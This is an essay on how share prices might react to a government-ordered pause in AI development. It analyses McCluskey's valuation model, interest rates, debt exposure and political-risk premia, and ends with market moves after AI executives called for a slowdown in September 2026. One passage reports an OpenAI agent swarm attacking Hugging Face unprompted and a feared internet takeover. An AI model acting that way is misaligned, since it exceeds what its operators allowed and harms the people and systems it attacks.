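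Every version of the model includes a restart. One reader asked McCluskey how likely his scenario was, and another doubted that two years would be enough to make advanced AI safe. He replied that he didn't expect governments to agree to wait for that, and that both the pause and the restart would probably be messy compromises, partly about jobs. His guess is reasonable, but investors would still see some chance of a pause that never ended, or of something worse, and the model doesn't estimate prices for those outcomes.

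Even so, the loss in that one future is large. In McCluskey's model, AI companies lose 43 percent of their value at once and are still down 34 percent after the panic has passed. The last LessWrong reply assumed that investors would lose little if governments soon lifted a pause, and a two-year delay does take only 13 percent off the value of AI profits at a 7 percent discount rate. But that calculation assumes the same profits arrive two years late, whereas in McCluskey's model most of them never arrive.

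The loss from a temporary pause is one of the two inputs to the mixture formula, so a higher figure raises the estimate. If investors also saw a 15 percent chance that governments would dismantle compute and leave AI companies worthless, the immediate loss for those companies would rise from 43 to 51 percent.

### Would investors expect 30 percent growth?

A pause can only take away growth that investors were expecting, and few economists expect anything like 30 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 leading economists gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent yearly growth for the United States. In a scenario of rapid progress, with AI running businesses as well as a competent chief executive by 2030, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between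 1 and 7 percent. At 3.5 percent a year, the American economy would produce about $55 trillion in 2050. On McCluskey's no-pause path, AI companies would take in almost four times as much in 2040, though some of that money would come from other countries.

The economists were cautious because factories and power plants take years to build, businesses adopt new tools slowly, and no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10 percent. McCluskey took part in the same survey as a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he describes himself as the most confident of the superforecasters that progress would be rapid. He forecast 32 percent yearly growth between 2030 and 2050. He argues that human-level AI would act like a rapid increase in population, because it would remove the shortage of workers that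 limits growth today.

McCluskey may be right about the economy, but the size of the crash depends on what investors believe on the day of the announcement. He accepts this, and offers the 30 percent as a guess at what markets will predict in 2028, after AI's abilities have surprised them in 2027. He calls this kind of assumption his most controversial. If investors in 2028 still agreed with the economists, they would have much less to lose, and even his mildest case, an 18.9 percent fall, might be too severe.

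The starting prices in the model fit poorly with such a surprise. Hoffman's figures imply that the S&P 500 was worth about $68 trillion in July 2026. McCluskey's $72 trillion for the eve of the pause is only 5 percent higher, even though investors are supposed to have come to expect the economy to grow by 30 percent a year in the meantime. That expectation should have raised AI share prices a lot. The pause would then start from higher prices that depended more on expected growth, so both the dollar loss and the percentage fall could be larger than in his table.

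Prices could also rise further than expected profits justify, which the model assumes hasn't happened. In *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* (May 2026), McCluskey compared the mood among AI investors to that between late 1998 and the autumn of 1999, shortly before the dot-com crash. He thought few AI shares were overvalued yet, but he expected a bigger bubble than the one in internet shares and had been selling steadily since April. If he is right about the bubble, a pause in 2028 could set off a fall that was coming anyway, making it hard to tell how much of the loss the pause had caused.

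### The cushion from lower interest rates

McCluskey expects interest rates in 2029 to be 4 percentage points lower with a pause than without one, which would support share prices. The $100 share price in the earlier example was based on $4 of profit next year, 6 percent growth and a 10 percent discount rate. If a pause cut expected growth to 4 percent and changed nothing else, the share would fall to $67. If the discount rate also dropped to 9 percent, the share would fall only to $80.

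Both of his rates are high by recent standards. The US government's ten-year borrowing cost was 5.06 percent at the start of December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). In economic theory, AI would tend to push rates up because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. A Reuters columnist thinks bond markets may already be adjusting to the latest AI spending plans. A pause would weaken both pressures.

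Bond yields have tended to fall when AI makes progress. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) used release dates from that paper to study the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Its four estimates of the natural rate each fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total around the releases, even though the rate rose by roughly one point over the period.

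If AI progress lowers yields, a pause might raise them, and falling yields would then not soften shareholders' losses. Andrews and Farboodi discuss one possible reason, which is that AI progress improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. A pause would undo that. But they found no rise in yields after disappointing releases, so a pause might not raise them either. Both studies also cover only the days or weeks around a release, so they would miss a gradual rise caused by years of data-centre building. McCluskey could be right about the direction, but 4 percentage points is far more than either study measured.

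### From $840 trillion to $20 trillion

In the model's summary, the present value of the AI revenue lost by 2040 is $112 trillion, and the resulting loss in the AI sector's market value is $840 trillion, far more than the $20 trillion fall. The $840 trillion figure is impossible as a forecast of share prices, because the model's AI companies are worth only $37 trillion before the pause and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

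The $840 trillion is 7.5 times the $112 trillion. Multiplying by 7.5 counts future revenue twice, because the $112 trillion already covers thirteen years. Investors might well value a fast-growing company at 7.5 times one year's revenue, since they expect many more years of revenue to follow. Multiplying the $112 trillion by a profit margin would make more sense. If companies kept 20 cents of each dollar as profit, the lost profits would be worth about $22 trillion today, close to the market fall in McCluskey's table.

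The match is partly luck, because the calculation stops in 2040, when the gap between the two revenue paths is still growing. Investors who believed in the no-pause path would also pay for the years after 2040, and would value AI companies at far more than $37 trillion. The model's starting prices make sense only if investors doubt that the boom will come or that shareholders will get the profits.

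Prices in 2026 suggest that investors have similar doubts. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) estimates how much revenue the leading labs would need to justify their valuations. In its main case, they need a combined $2.8 trillion a year by the tenth year, or $5.4 trillion if the valuations are as high as some news reports suggest. McCluskey forecasts industry revenue of $48 trillion in 2036 without a pause and $9.7 trillion with one. His figures cover more companies than the labs, but the labs could still justify their main-case valuations after a pause by earning 29 percent of that revenue. On those numbers, a 69 percent fall in their value looks too large, unless investors become much more optimistic before 2028.

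The $840 trillion figure is therefore best ignored. Ignoring it does little to weaken the sector estimates, which cannot have come from dividing it among companies. They depend more on McCluskey's judgement of how far investors would mark down each kind of company, and a reader who disagreed with him could reasonably change any of them by ten points or more.

### The economy, the market and money that moves to other shares

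A commenter on LessWrong thought the model seemed to confuse the market with the economy. An economy can grow very fast without enriching shareholders, for example if competition forces AI companies to pass their savings on to customers. Another reader, who favours a pause, argued that the returns investors hope for would require AI to replace so much human labour that it would cause political turmoil. Voters might respond with heavy taxes or strict limits even if governments never ordered a pause. Both points imply that shareholders would earn less without a pause than McCluskey assumes, so they would also lose less from one.

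The first commenter also objected that investors who sell AI shares buy whatever looks most promising next, often within days, while businesses and workers adjust more slowly. This affects McCluskey's estimate that companies outside AI would lose 12 percent. If their shares held steady instead, the S&P 500 would fall 22 percent, and if they rose by 10 percent, it would fall 17 percent. They would have to gain 45 percent to offset the whole loss on AI shares.

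Some of these companies might gain from a pause because AI threatens their business. Shares of IBM, Mastercard and other companies dropped in February 2026 after Citrini Research published its scenario of an AI-driven crisis. But most companies benefit when the economy grows. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which AI agents wrote to the economist's specification, gives an example in which a sudden leap in AI raises total output by half. Companies outside AI see their share of all dividends shrink from 85 to 68 percent, but their own dividends still rise by 20 percent because the total is larger. AI companies' dividends more than triple. Cancelling such a leap would hurt both groups, and AI companies far more, as in McCluskey's table.

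Recent trading gives the objection some support. Bianco found that over the year to October 2026, the correlation between AI companies and the rest of the index had turned slightly negative, so the two groups no longer tended to fall in the same months. That may not hold on the day of an announcement, when frightened investors tend to sell everything. McCluskey's own figures are consistent with money moving into companies outside AI later, since those companies are back within 1 percent of their old value after a year.

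## What could make the fall deeper or shallower

Discounting accounts for profits that arrive late or never, but not for loans that fall due in the meantime or companies that would benefit if AI stopped improving. McCluskey's model roughly allows for panic selling, lower training costs and cheaper compute, but a higher premium for political risk would come on top of his 27.8 percent.

AI shares can fall a long way before a government announces anything. On 5 November 2026, after Democrats won the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, losing $2.5 trillion in value on its worst day since April 2025. Investors feared that Democrats would slow data centre construction, according to *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. They also worried about smaller firms that were already struggling to raise money.

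### Investors who have to sell

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI shares and borrowed half the money to buy them. Its lender requires the fund's own stake to be at least 40 percent of its holdings. If the shares fall 30 percent, the holdings are worth $70 million, the debt is still $50 million, and the fund's own stake is $20 million, or 29 percent. To get back to 40 percent, the fund must sell $20 million of shares and put the money toward the loan. A fund with no debt could have kept all its shares. If the sales push prices down another 5 percent, the indebted fund must sell again, though only about $4 million this time.

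The rounds of selling usually shrink like this, but they can be large if many funds have borrowed to buy the same shares. This happened to some extent in the autumn of 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found that weaknesses it had already identified in the financial system had amplified some market moves, but that spillovers between markets were limited. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing contributed to the moves, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In the week before the report, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, some of which they soon regained.

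That is mildly reassuring, but McCluskey's first-day loss is five times as large. The Bank thinks that after a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell government bonds. Those sales would push up bond yields, which a pause was supposed to lower, and shareholders would lose some of the cushion from lower interest rates, at least for a while. Forced selling alone shouldn't do much lasting damage to share prices, because investors with cash can buy shares they think are underpriced.

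### Debts that a pause would not cancel

Companies' own borrowing also magnifies their shareholders' losses. If a data-centre owner has $100 million of buildings and chips and $60 million of debt, its shareholders own the remaining $40 million. A pause that cuts the value of the buildings and chips by 30 percent leaves the shareholders with $10 million, a loss of 75 percent. At this point the total loss is $30 million, the same as it would be without debt, but it all comes out of the shareholders' $40 million. The total grows if the company defaults, because bankruptcy is expensive and lenders who have lost money may refuse credit to healthy companies.

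According to Morningstar, the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, but this is less than a fifth of the $22 trillion at which McCluskey values the companies before a pause. They could lose a third of their market value and still be worth several times what they owe.

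The weaker points are the AI labs and the separate companies that investors set up to own chips and data centres. The Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. AMD, for example, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion.

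In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. The Reuters report, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gives the terms.

| Partner | Planned spending | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it pays regardless of usage |
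| Amazon | $110 billion | No, it pays regardless of usage |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

By November, Anthropic's total commitments had grown to $895.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this came with conditions or termination rights. That leaves about $682 billion that Anthropic can't easily escape. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

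Anthropic's payments for computing power are spread out until 2045. An amended filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than that year's bill. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for its computing power, and a ban on training new models would make growth harder. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast of demand, near the 10th percentile. That leaves some room for disappointment, but the forecast may not allow for a government ban.

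During a pause, Anthropic could still use its computing capacity to serve customers. If it could not pay for that capacity, its suppliers would share the loss. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. If the lease payments stopped, that company's lenders would be left with used chips. Broadcom, which has promised to support the chips' resale value for the senior lenders, would have to cover part of the shortfall. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which own stakes in Anthropic, would also lose a large customer.

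After dismantling, suppliers would have no computing capacity to deliver, and the companies would probably go to court over who still owed what. A verdict would move money from one company to another, so an investor who owned shares in all of them would gain nothing from it.

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has listed late profits among the threats that AI investment poses to financial stability (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). Even the mildest pause would delay some of those profits.

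### Why companies would put off new factories

A pause could also stop companies from investing in projects they expect to be profitable. Suppose a chipmaker can build a factory for $10 billion, and governments will decide in a year whether AI development may resume at full speed. The factory will be worth $20 billion if they allow it and $2 billion if they don't. The company thinks a full restart is 60 percent likely and uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

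If the company builds now, its expected gain is 0.6 × $20 billion + 0.4 × $2 billion − $10 billion, or $2.8 billion. If it waits, it builds only after good news, and its expected gain is 0.6 × ($20 billion − $10 billion) / 1.10, or about $5.5 billion. Waiting is worth almost twice as much, even though building now would make money on average. The company would build immediately only if it thought the chance of a full restart was above about 90 percent, compared with 44 percent if it had no option to wait.

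Ben Bernanke, Robert Pindyck, Avinash Dixit and other economists worked out this theory in the 1980s. It depends on the company being unable to get its money back. If the company could sell the unwanted factory for $9 billion instead of $2 billion, building now would be slightly better than waiting. Data centres are closer to the $9 billion case because their owners can use them to run existing models during a pause, while a new factory for advanced chips is closer to the $2 billion case.

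*Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2010) cites research on how policy uncertainty affects investment. One study found that companies invest less in the years before major elections. Another, a theoretical paper by Dani Rodrik, showed that even moderate uncertainty about policy can act like a heavy tax on investment.

Waiting is good for a company's share price because it is better than building the wrong factory, but the company's suppliers lose the order. In the example, no chipmaker would order chipmaking machines until governments had decided, even if every chipmaker thought a full restart was 80 percent likely. Simple discounting would miss this and suggest that most of those orders were safe. ASML and the construction companies could lose a year or more of new business. Chip factories also take years to build, so the delay would leave AI companies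 short of chips after the restart. Governments could prevent much of this by publishing the restart date and the later rules at the start, if companies believed them.

### The premium for political risk

Shareholders as a group can't wait for an answer the way a chipmaker can, because somebody has to own the shares in the meantime. They can only insist on a lower price, and Pastor and Veronesi built a model to estimate how much lower.

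In the model, each government policy raises or lowers companies' profitability by an amount nobody knows in advance. Investors learn the amount gradually by watching profits. When a government replaces the policy, what they have learned becomes useless, and they demand a higher return for holding shares while they start again, which pushes prices down. Prices can still rise if the old policy was bad enough, but investors usually expect such a change and have already priced it in. Changes that surprise them are more often harmful. Share prices therefore fall on average when a new policy is introduced, even though it is as likely to help profits as to hurt them.

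| Time since profits began to disappoint | Moderate uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5 years | 1% | 4.6% |
| 1 year | 4% | 18% |

*Average fall in share prices when a government announces a new policy, in Pastor and Veronesi's model.*

When uncertainty is high, investors know less about how the new policy would affect profits and whether the government will adopt it. The fall is smaller after a long run of poor profits because investors then expect the government to act. A pause in the middle of an AI boom would be closer to the bottom row, or beyond it, because profits would not have disappointed.

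The 18 percent excludes the profits that a pause would certainly destroy, because new policies in the model are neutral for profits on average. But it is probably too high for a temporary pause. The government in the model chooses a policy once and cannot change it later, whereas investors in a pause would expect to learn the later rules within a few years. The model also applies the same uncertainty to every company, although AI rules pose less risk to a bakery than to Nvidia.

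Shares in fast-growing companies would fall most if the premium rose. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate lowers the price of the $100 share in the earlier example to 4 / (0.11 − 0.06), or $80. A company that earns $8 and grows at 2 percent is also worth $100 before the increase, but the extra point lowers its value only to $89.

Diversification would also protect investors less than usual. In the model, when uncertainty is moderate and profits have disappointed for five years, the correlation between two companies' shares rises from 30 to 62 percent after a policy change, because the same political news now affects both. A follow-up paper, *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia* (2011), found that the premium is larger when the economy is weak and that markets tend to react worse to deeper reforms. A pause would count as a deep reform, and it could weaken an economy that had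 relied on AI investment for about a third of its growth.

### Lower bills and cheaper compute

A company that stops training new models saves the money it would have spent on training. How much this helps its shareholders depends on the profits they expected from that spending. Cancelling a $100 investment in AI gains them $20 if they expected it to produce profits worth only $80 today, and nothing if they expected $100. Many investors may expect AI spending to return less than it costs, since each company has a reason to overspend when it fears falling behind its rivals, and a government pause would stop the rivals too. If so, that would help explain the rise in hyperscalers' shares in September 2026.

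Most of the saving disappears for the market as a whole, because the $100 would have gone to suppliers such as Nvidia. If the suppliers would have kept $50 of it as profit, shareholders in the buyer and the suppliers, including index funds that own both, together lose $30.

Companies also can't cancel everything. A commenter on the 2025 LessWrong essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* pointed out that AI companies can cut training and research quickly, but the larger build-out for serving customers needs years of use to pay for itself. A slowdown would therefore mainly hurt cloud providers. AI companies might end up about as well off as before, because the glut would make compute cheap.

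The essay makes the same point, noting that compute made up over half of the leading labs' costs. An AI company with $100 million of revenue, $50 million of compute bills and $40 million of other costs makes $10 million of profit. If compute becomes 20 percent cheaper and the company doesn't have to pass the saving on to its customers, its profit doubles. But lower prices help only companies that buy compute at current prices. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon the agreed sums, while a start-up with no long contracts could undercut it.

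Compute would also be cheap only in a pause. If governments instead dismantled most of the world's AI chips, any company allowed to keep some could charge far more for their use.

### Companies that AI threatens

The sell-off that followed Citrini Research's scenario in February 2026 gives some idea of which companies might gain from a pause. In the scenario, AI does so much white-collar work that US unemployment reaches 10.2 percent by June 2028. Output keeps growing, but laid-off workers spend less, and companies respond by buying more AI. AI agents also create dozens of rivals to the delivery company DoorDash and find ways to avoid card fees. According to Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling*, shares in DoorDash, Uber, Visa, American Express, the software company ServiceNow and the private-equity firms Blackstone and KKR fell after the scenario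 was published.

Software shares had been falling for weeks. By then they were a third below their peak of the previous year, according to an *Economist* article quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. If fear of AI had caused the entire drop, removing that fear would raise the shares by 50 percent.

The Center asked its panel of finance economists whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees. When answers were weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. One panelist, Anil Kashyap, thought the Citrini scenario had large organisations responding far faster than they plausibly could.

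If most of those with an opinion are right, AI poses little threat to these companies, and a pause would do little for their long-run profits. Their shares could still jump on the day of the announcement. The question was about valuations at the time of the poll, which investors had already marked down. An investor who sold Visa because of AI might buy it back after a pause, whether or not selling had been sensible.

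The bigger obstacle to a rally is that a pause would leave existing models in use. Many investors blamed the fall in software shares on Claude Cowork, a work assistant that Anthropic had already released. Customers would still have it during a halt to new training, and could spend the pause learning how to replace their software with it. Dismantling would remove more of the threat, but software companies need chips too. Gains for threatened companies would probably reduce the market's fall by a few points at most, since AI threatens only some of the companies outside the AI industry.

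### Would investors pay for a lower risk of catastrophe?

Shareholders would benefit as much as anyone from a lower risk that superintelligence kills everyone, which might be a reason for share prices to rise when governments announce a pause.

A yearly chance of extinction lowers a share's price in the same way as a higher discount rate, because next year's profit is worth something only if people are alive to spend it. In the earlier example, a pause that cuts growth from 6 to 4 percent lowers the price from $100 to $67. If the pause also removed a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to about 18 percent over ten years, the discount rate would fall from 10 to 8 percent. The price would then be 4 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $100, and shareholders would break even.

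Some experts' estimates are not far below that. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. But a temporary pause might only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

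Share prices can recover in this way only if fear of extinction had lowered them, and there are good reasons to doubt that it had. An investor who fears a recession can sell shares and buy bonds, but one who fears extinction gains nothing from the switch because the bonds would be worthless too. Betting on extinction is also pointless, since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. The sensible response is to save less and spend more now. If enough people did this, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings, and all long-term assets would lose value.

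Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore look for beliefs about AI in real interest rates instead of share prices. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × growth

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent, growth at 2 percent and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3 percent. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5 percent, and growth of 30 percent with no extinction raises it to 31 percent. Interest rates should thus rise if people expect advanced AI, whether they expect it to make them rich or to kill them.

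The paper presents new evidence that higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and survey data from 89 countries gives similar results. Even in theory, faster growth could raise or lower share prices, because it raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

If the theory is right, a pause would lower interest rates both by reducing expected growth and by making extinction less likely. But in an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either investors expected no transformative AI for decades or they were badly wrong. Either way, fear of extinction was adding little to rates, so a pause could not have lowered them much by easing that fear. Yields have since risen a great deal, and by November 2026 government bond yields in several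 rich countries were near their highest for two decades. But the Bank of England mainly blamed expensive energy and solid growth for the rise in Britain. It thought borrowing for AI investment might also be pushing up real rates worldwide.

It is also doubtful that people who expect a catastrophe save less. Money is useful to them only if they survive, so they may plan only for that case. Andrews and Farboodi also found that long-term yields fell after major AI releases, which fits the theory poorly.

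Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has produced models with opposite results for interest rates. In Maresca (2025), the expectation of transformative AI pushes rates up well before any breakthrough. In a newer paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the riskless rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. In that model, cancelling the AI boom would raise the riskless rate but cut the premium for shares by more than 14 points. Shareholders would lose the growth, but the much lower discount rate would be a far larger cushion than McCluskey's 4 points.

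Because the theory is so unsettled, a forecast of share prices should probably include little or no gain from reduced extinction risk. A fall in the market wouldn't show whether a pause was worthwhile, because it would measure lost profits fairly well but hardly measure the value of staying alive. Pastor and Veronesi similarly conclude that nobody can judge a reform by the stock market's response.

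### What investors would infer from the announcement

Governments rarely give up trillions of dollars without a reason, and investors would want to know what it was. They might conclude that officials had seen something frightening, and the announcement could then make people more afraid even though it was meant to make them safer.

Suppose investors give a 5 percent chance that AI is about to become gravely dangerous. They think governments would order a pause with 80 percent probability if it were, and with 10 percent probability if it weren't, perhaps to please voters worried about jobs. After the announcement, the chance of grave danger is

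(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1)

or about 30 percent. The pause would have to remove five-sixths of the danger just to leave investors feeling as safe as they did the day before.

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story written as a news article, imagines a market fall after Anthropic unilaterally stops training. Nvidia drops 8.3 percent in two days, and a fictional analyst blames uncertainty about Anthropic's motives. The prices are invented, so they aren't evidence of how markets would react, but a reader made a useful point in the comments. The reader argued that Anthropic would never pause out of general caution, only because "something specific scared them", and that it would expect other specialists to be scared too. If investors thought the same, a voluntary pause by a leading lab could alarm them more than a government order that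 followed months of public debate.

In McCluskey's scenario, the accidents come first and everyone knows about them, so investors would learn little about the danger from the announcement and might even feel relieved that governments had acted. Markets would fall most on the first day if a secret discovery were followed by a sudden order.

A dismantling order would alarm investors even more than a pause, because governments would be so unlikely to issue one without cause. If investors thought governments had a 20 percent chance of issuing the order when the danger was grave and a 1 percent chance otherwise, the order would raise their estimate of the probability of grave danger from 5 percent to 51 percent. Dismantling would also remove more of the danger than a pause would, and for much longer, so investors might end up feeling safer, even though their portfolios had lost most of their value.

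## How shares moved when AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026

The closest thing so far to a market test of an AI pause came on Monday 14 September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development over the weekend. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent, far less than the 56 percent that McCluskey expects chipmakers to lose in an enforced pause. Shares in several of Nvidia's biggest customers rose.

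### What the executives asked for

On Saturday morning Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

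Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would cost its investors and suppliers very little.

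Three rivals agreed with Dario Amodei within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, posted "Dario is right" at 11 a.m. New York time. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

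The politicians were much less keen on a slowdown. President Trump told reporters in Ireland on Sunday that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and wanted to protect America's lead over China (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium the same day (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). In posts on Monday, Trump went further, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

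Stock markets were closed for nearly all of this, so Monday's prices reflect investors' responses to both the executives and the politicians, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Chipmakers would presumably have fallen further if the president had endorsed the essay.

### Monday's prices

Asian markets opened first. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell 3.3 percent because of losses at the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. In Tokyo, the investment group SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent. SoftBank's investors had a second reason to sell, because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its stake.

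Selling in New York was heaviest in the morning. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip shares, was down almost 6 percent when Roytburg (2026) wrote *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. At that point Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon was down about 1.6 percent. The Nasdaq recovered from an early loss of 1.3 percent to close 0.6 percent lower. The S&P 500 lost 0.5 percent, and more of its companies rose than fell.

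Alphabet and Meta probably closed higher than they had been in the morning. They dominate the S&P 500's communication services sector, which gained 2.79 percent that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The technology sector, which includes Nvidia, lost 1.67 percent.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building data centres and collect the returns on what they already own, at the expense of suppliers such as Nvidia. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which raised its cash flow because it kept using the warehouses it had.

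Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought a slowdown might not reduce spending at all. If OpenAI and Anthropic held back, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

### From a falling share to a probability

The arithmetic that turns a more likely pause into a lower share price also works in reverse. If an enforced pause would reduce a company's value by a fraction *L*, the rise in its probability, Δ*p*, is roughly

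Δ*p* ≈ fall / *L*

With McCluskey's 56 percent for *L*, Nvidia's 3.4 percent fall implies that a pause became about 6 percentage points more likely. The formula is exact only if investors had given a pause no chance beforehand. If they had already given it a 10 percent chance, the starting share price would have been a little lower, and the implied rise would be only slightly smaller, at 5.7 points.

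The choice of company matters much more. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) gives the day's fall for the memory-chip maker Micron, and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) gives the falls for several other companies.

| Company | Fall on 14 September | Implied rise in the probability of a pause |
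|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 1.2% | 2 points |
| Nvidia | 3.4% | 6 points |
| AMD | 4% | 7 points |
| Sandisk | about 5% | 9 points |
| Micron | 5.3% | 9 points |
| ASML | 6% | 11 points |

*Each estimate assumes that an enforced pause would cut the company's value by 56 percent.*

These companies' shares moved differently on the same news, so either a pause would hurt some of them much more than others or something else moved their shares. ASML's shares may have fallen further partly because trading in Amsterdam ends at 11:30 a.m. in New York, before the afternoon recovery. ASML may also have more to lose from a pause, since chipmakers would probably put off new factories.

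An event study would first subtract the return expected from the market's movement that day. The S&P 500 fell 0.5 percent, so if Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, the market's movement accounts for 1 percentage point of Nvidia's fall. The remaining 2.4 percent implies a rise of about 4 points. This adjustment probably removes too much, because the index fell partly because of fear of a slowdown.

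A better check is to ask what else should have happened if a pause had really become 6 points more likely.

| Group | McCluskey's immediate fall in a pause | Expected fall on 14 September | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 56% | 3.4% | Nvidia fell 3.4% |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | 2.0% | Three rose by 1.4% to 2% in the morning, and Amazon fell 1.6% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | 12% | 0.7% | More shares in the whole index rose than fell |
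| S&P 500 | 27.8% | 1.7% | Fell 0.5% |

The first row fits only because the 6-point rise in probability was calculated from Nvidia's fall. The other rows fit badly. Calculating the rise from the S&P 500 instead would give less than 2 points.

### A slowdown that is not a pause

The mismatch arose because the executives had not asked for a pause. In the essay, Amodei ruled out a halt to training. Luria doubted that companies were even slowing down, because none had announced a moratorium. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. Investors may have been pricing in a milder outcome, in which companies release models less often and spend less on chips.

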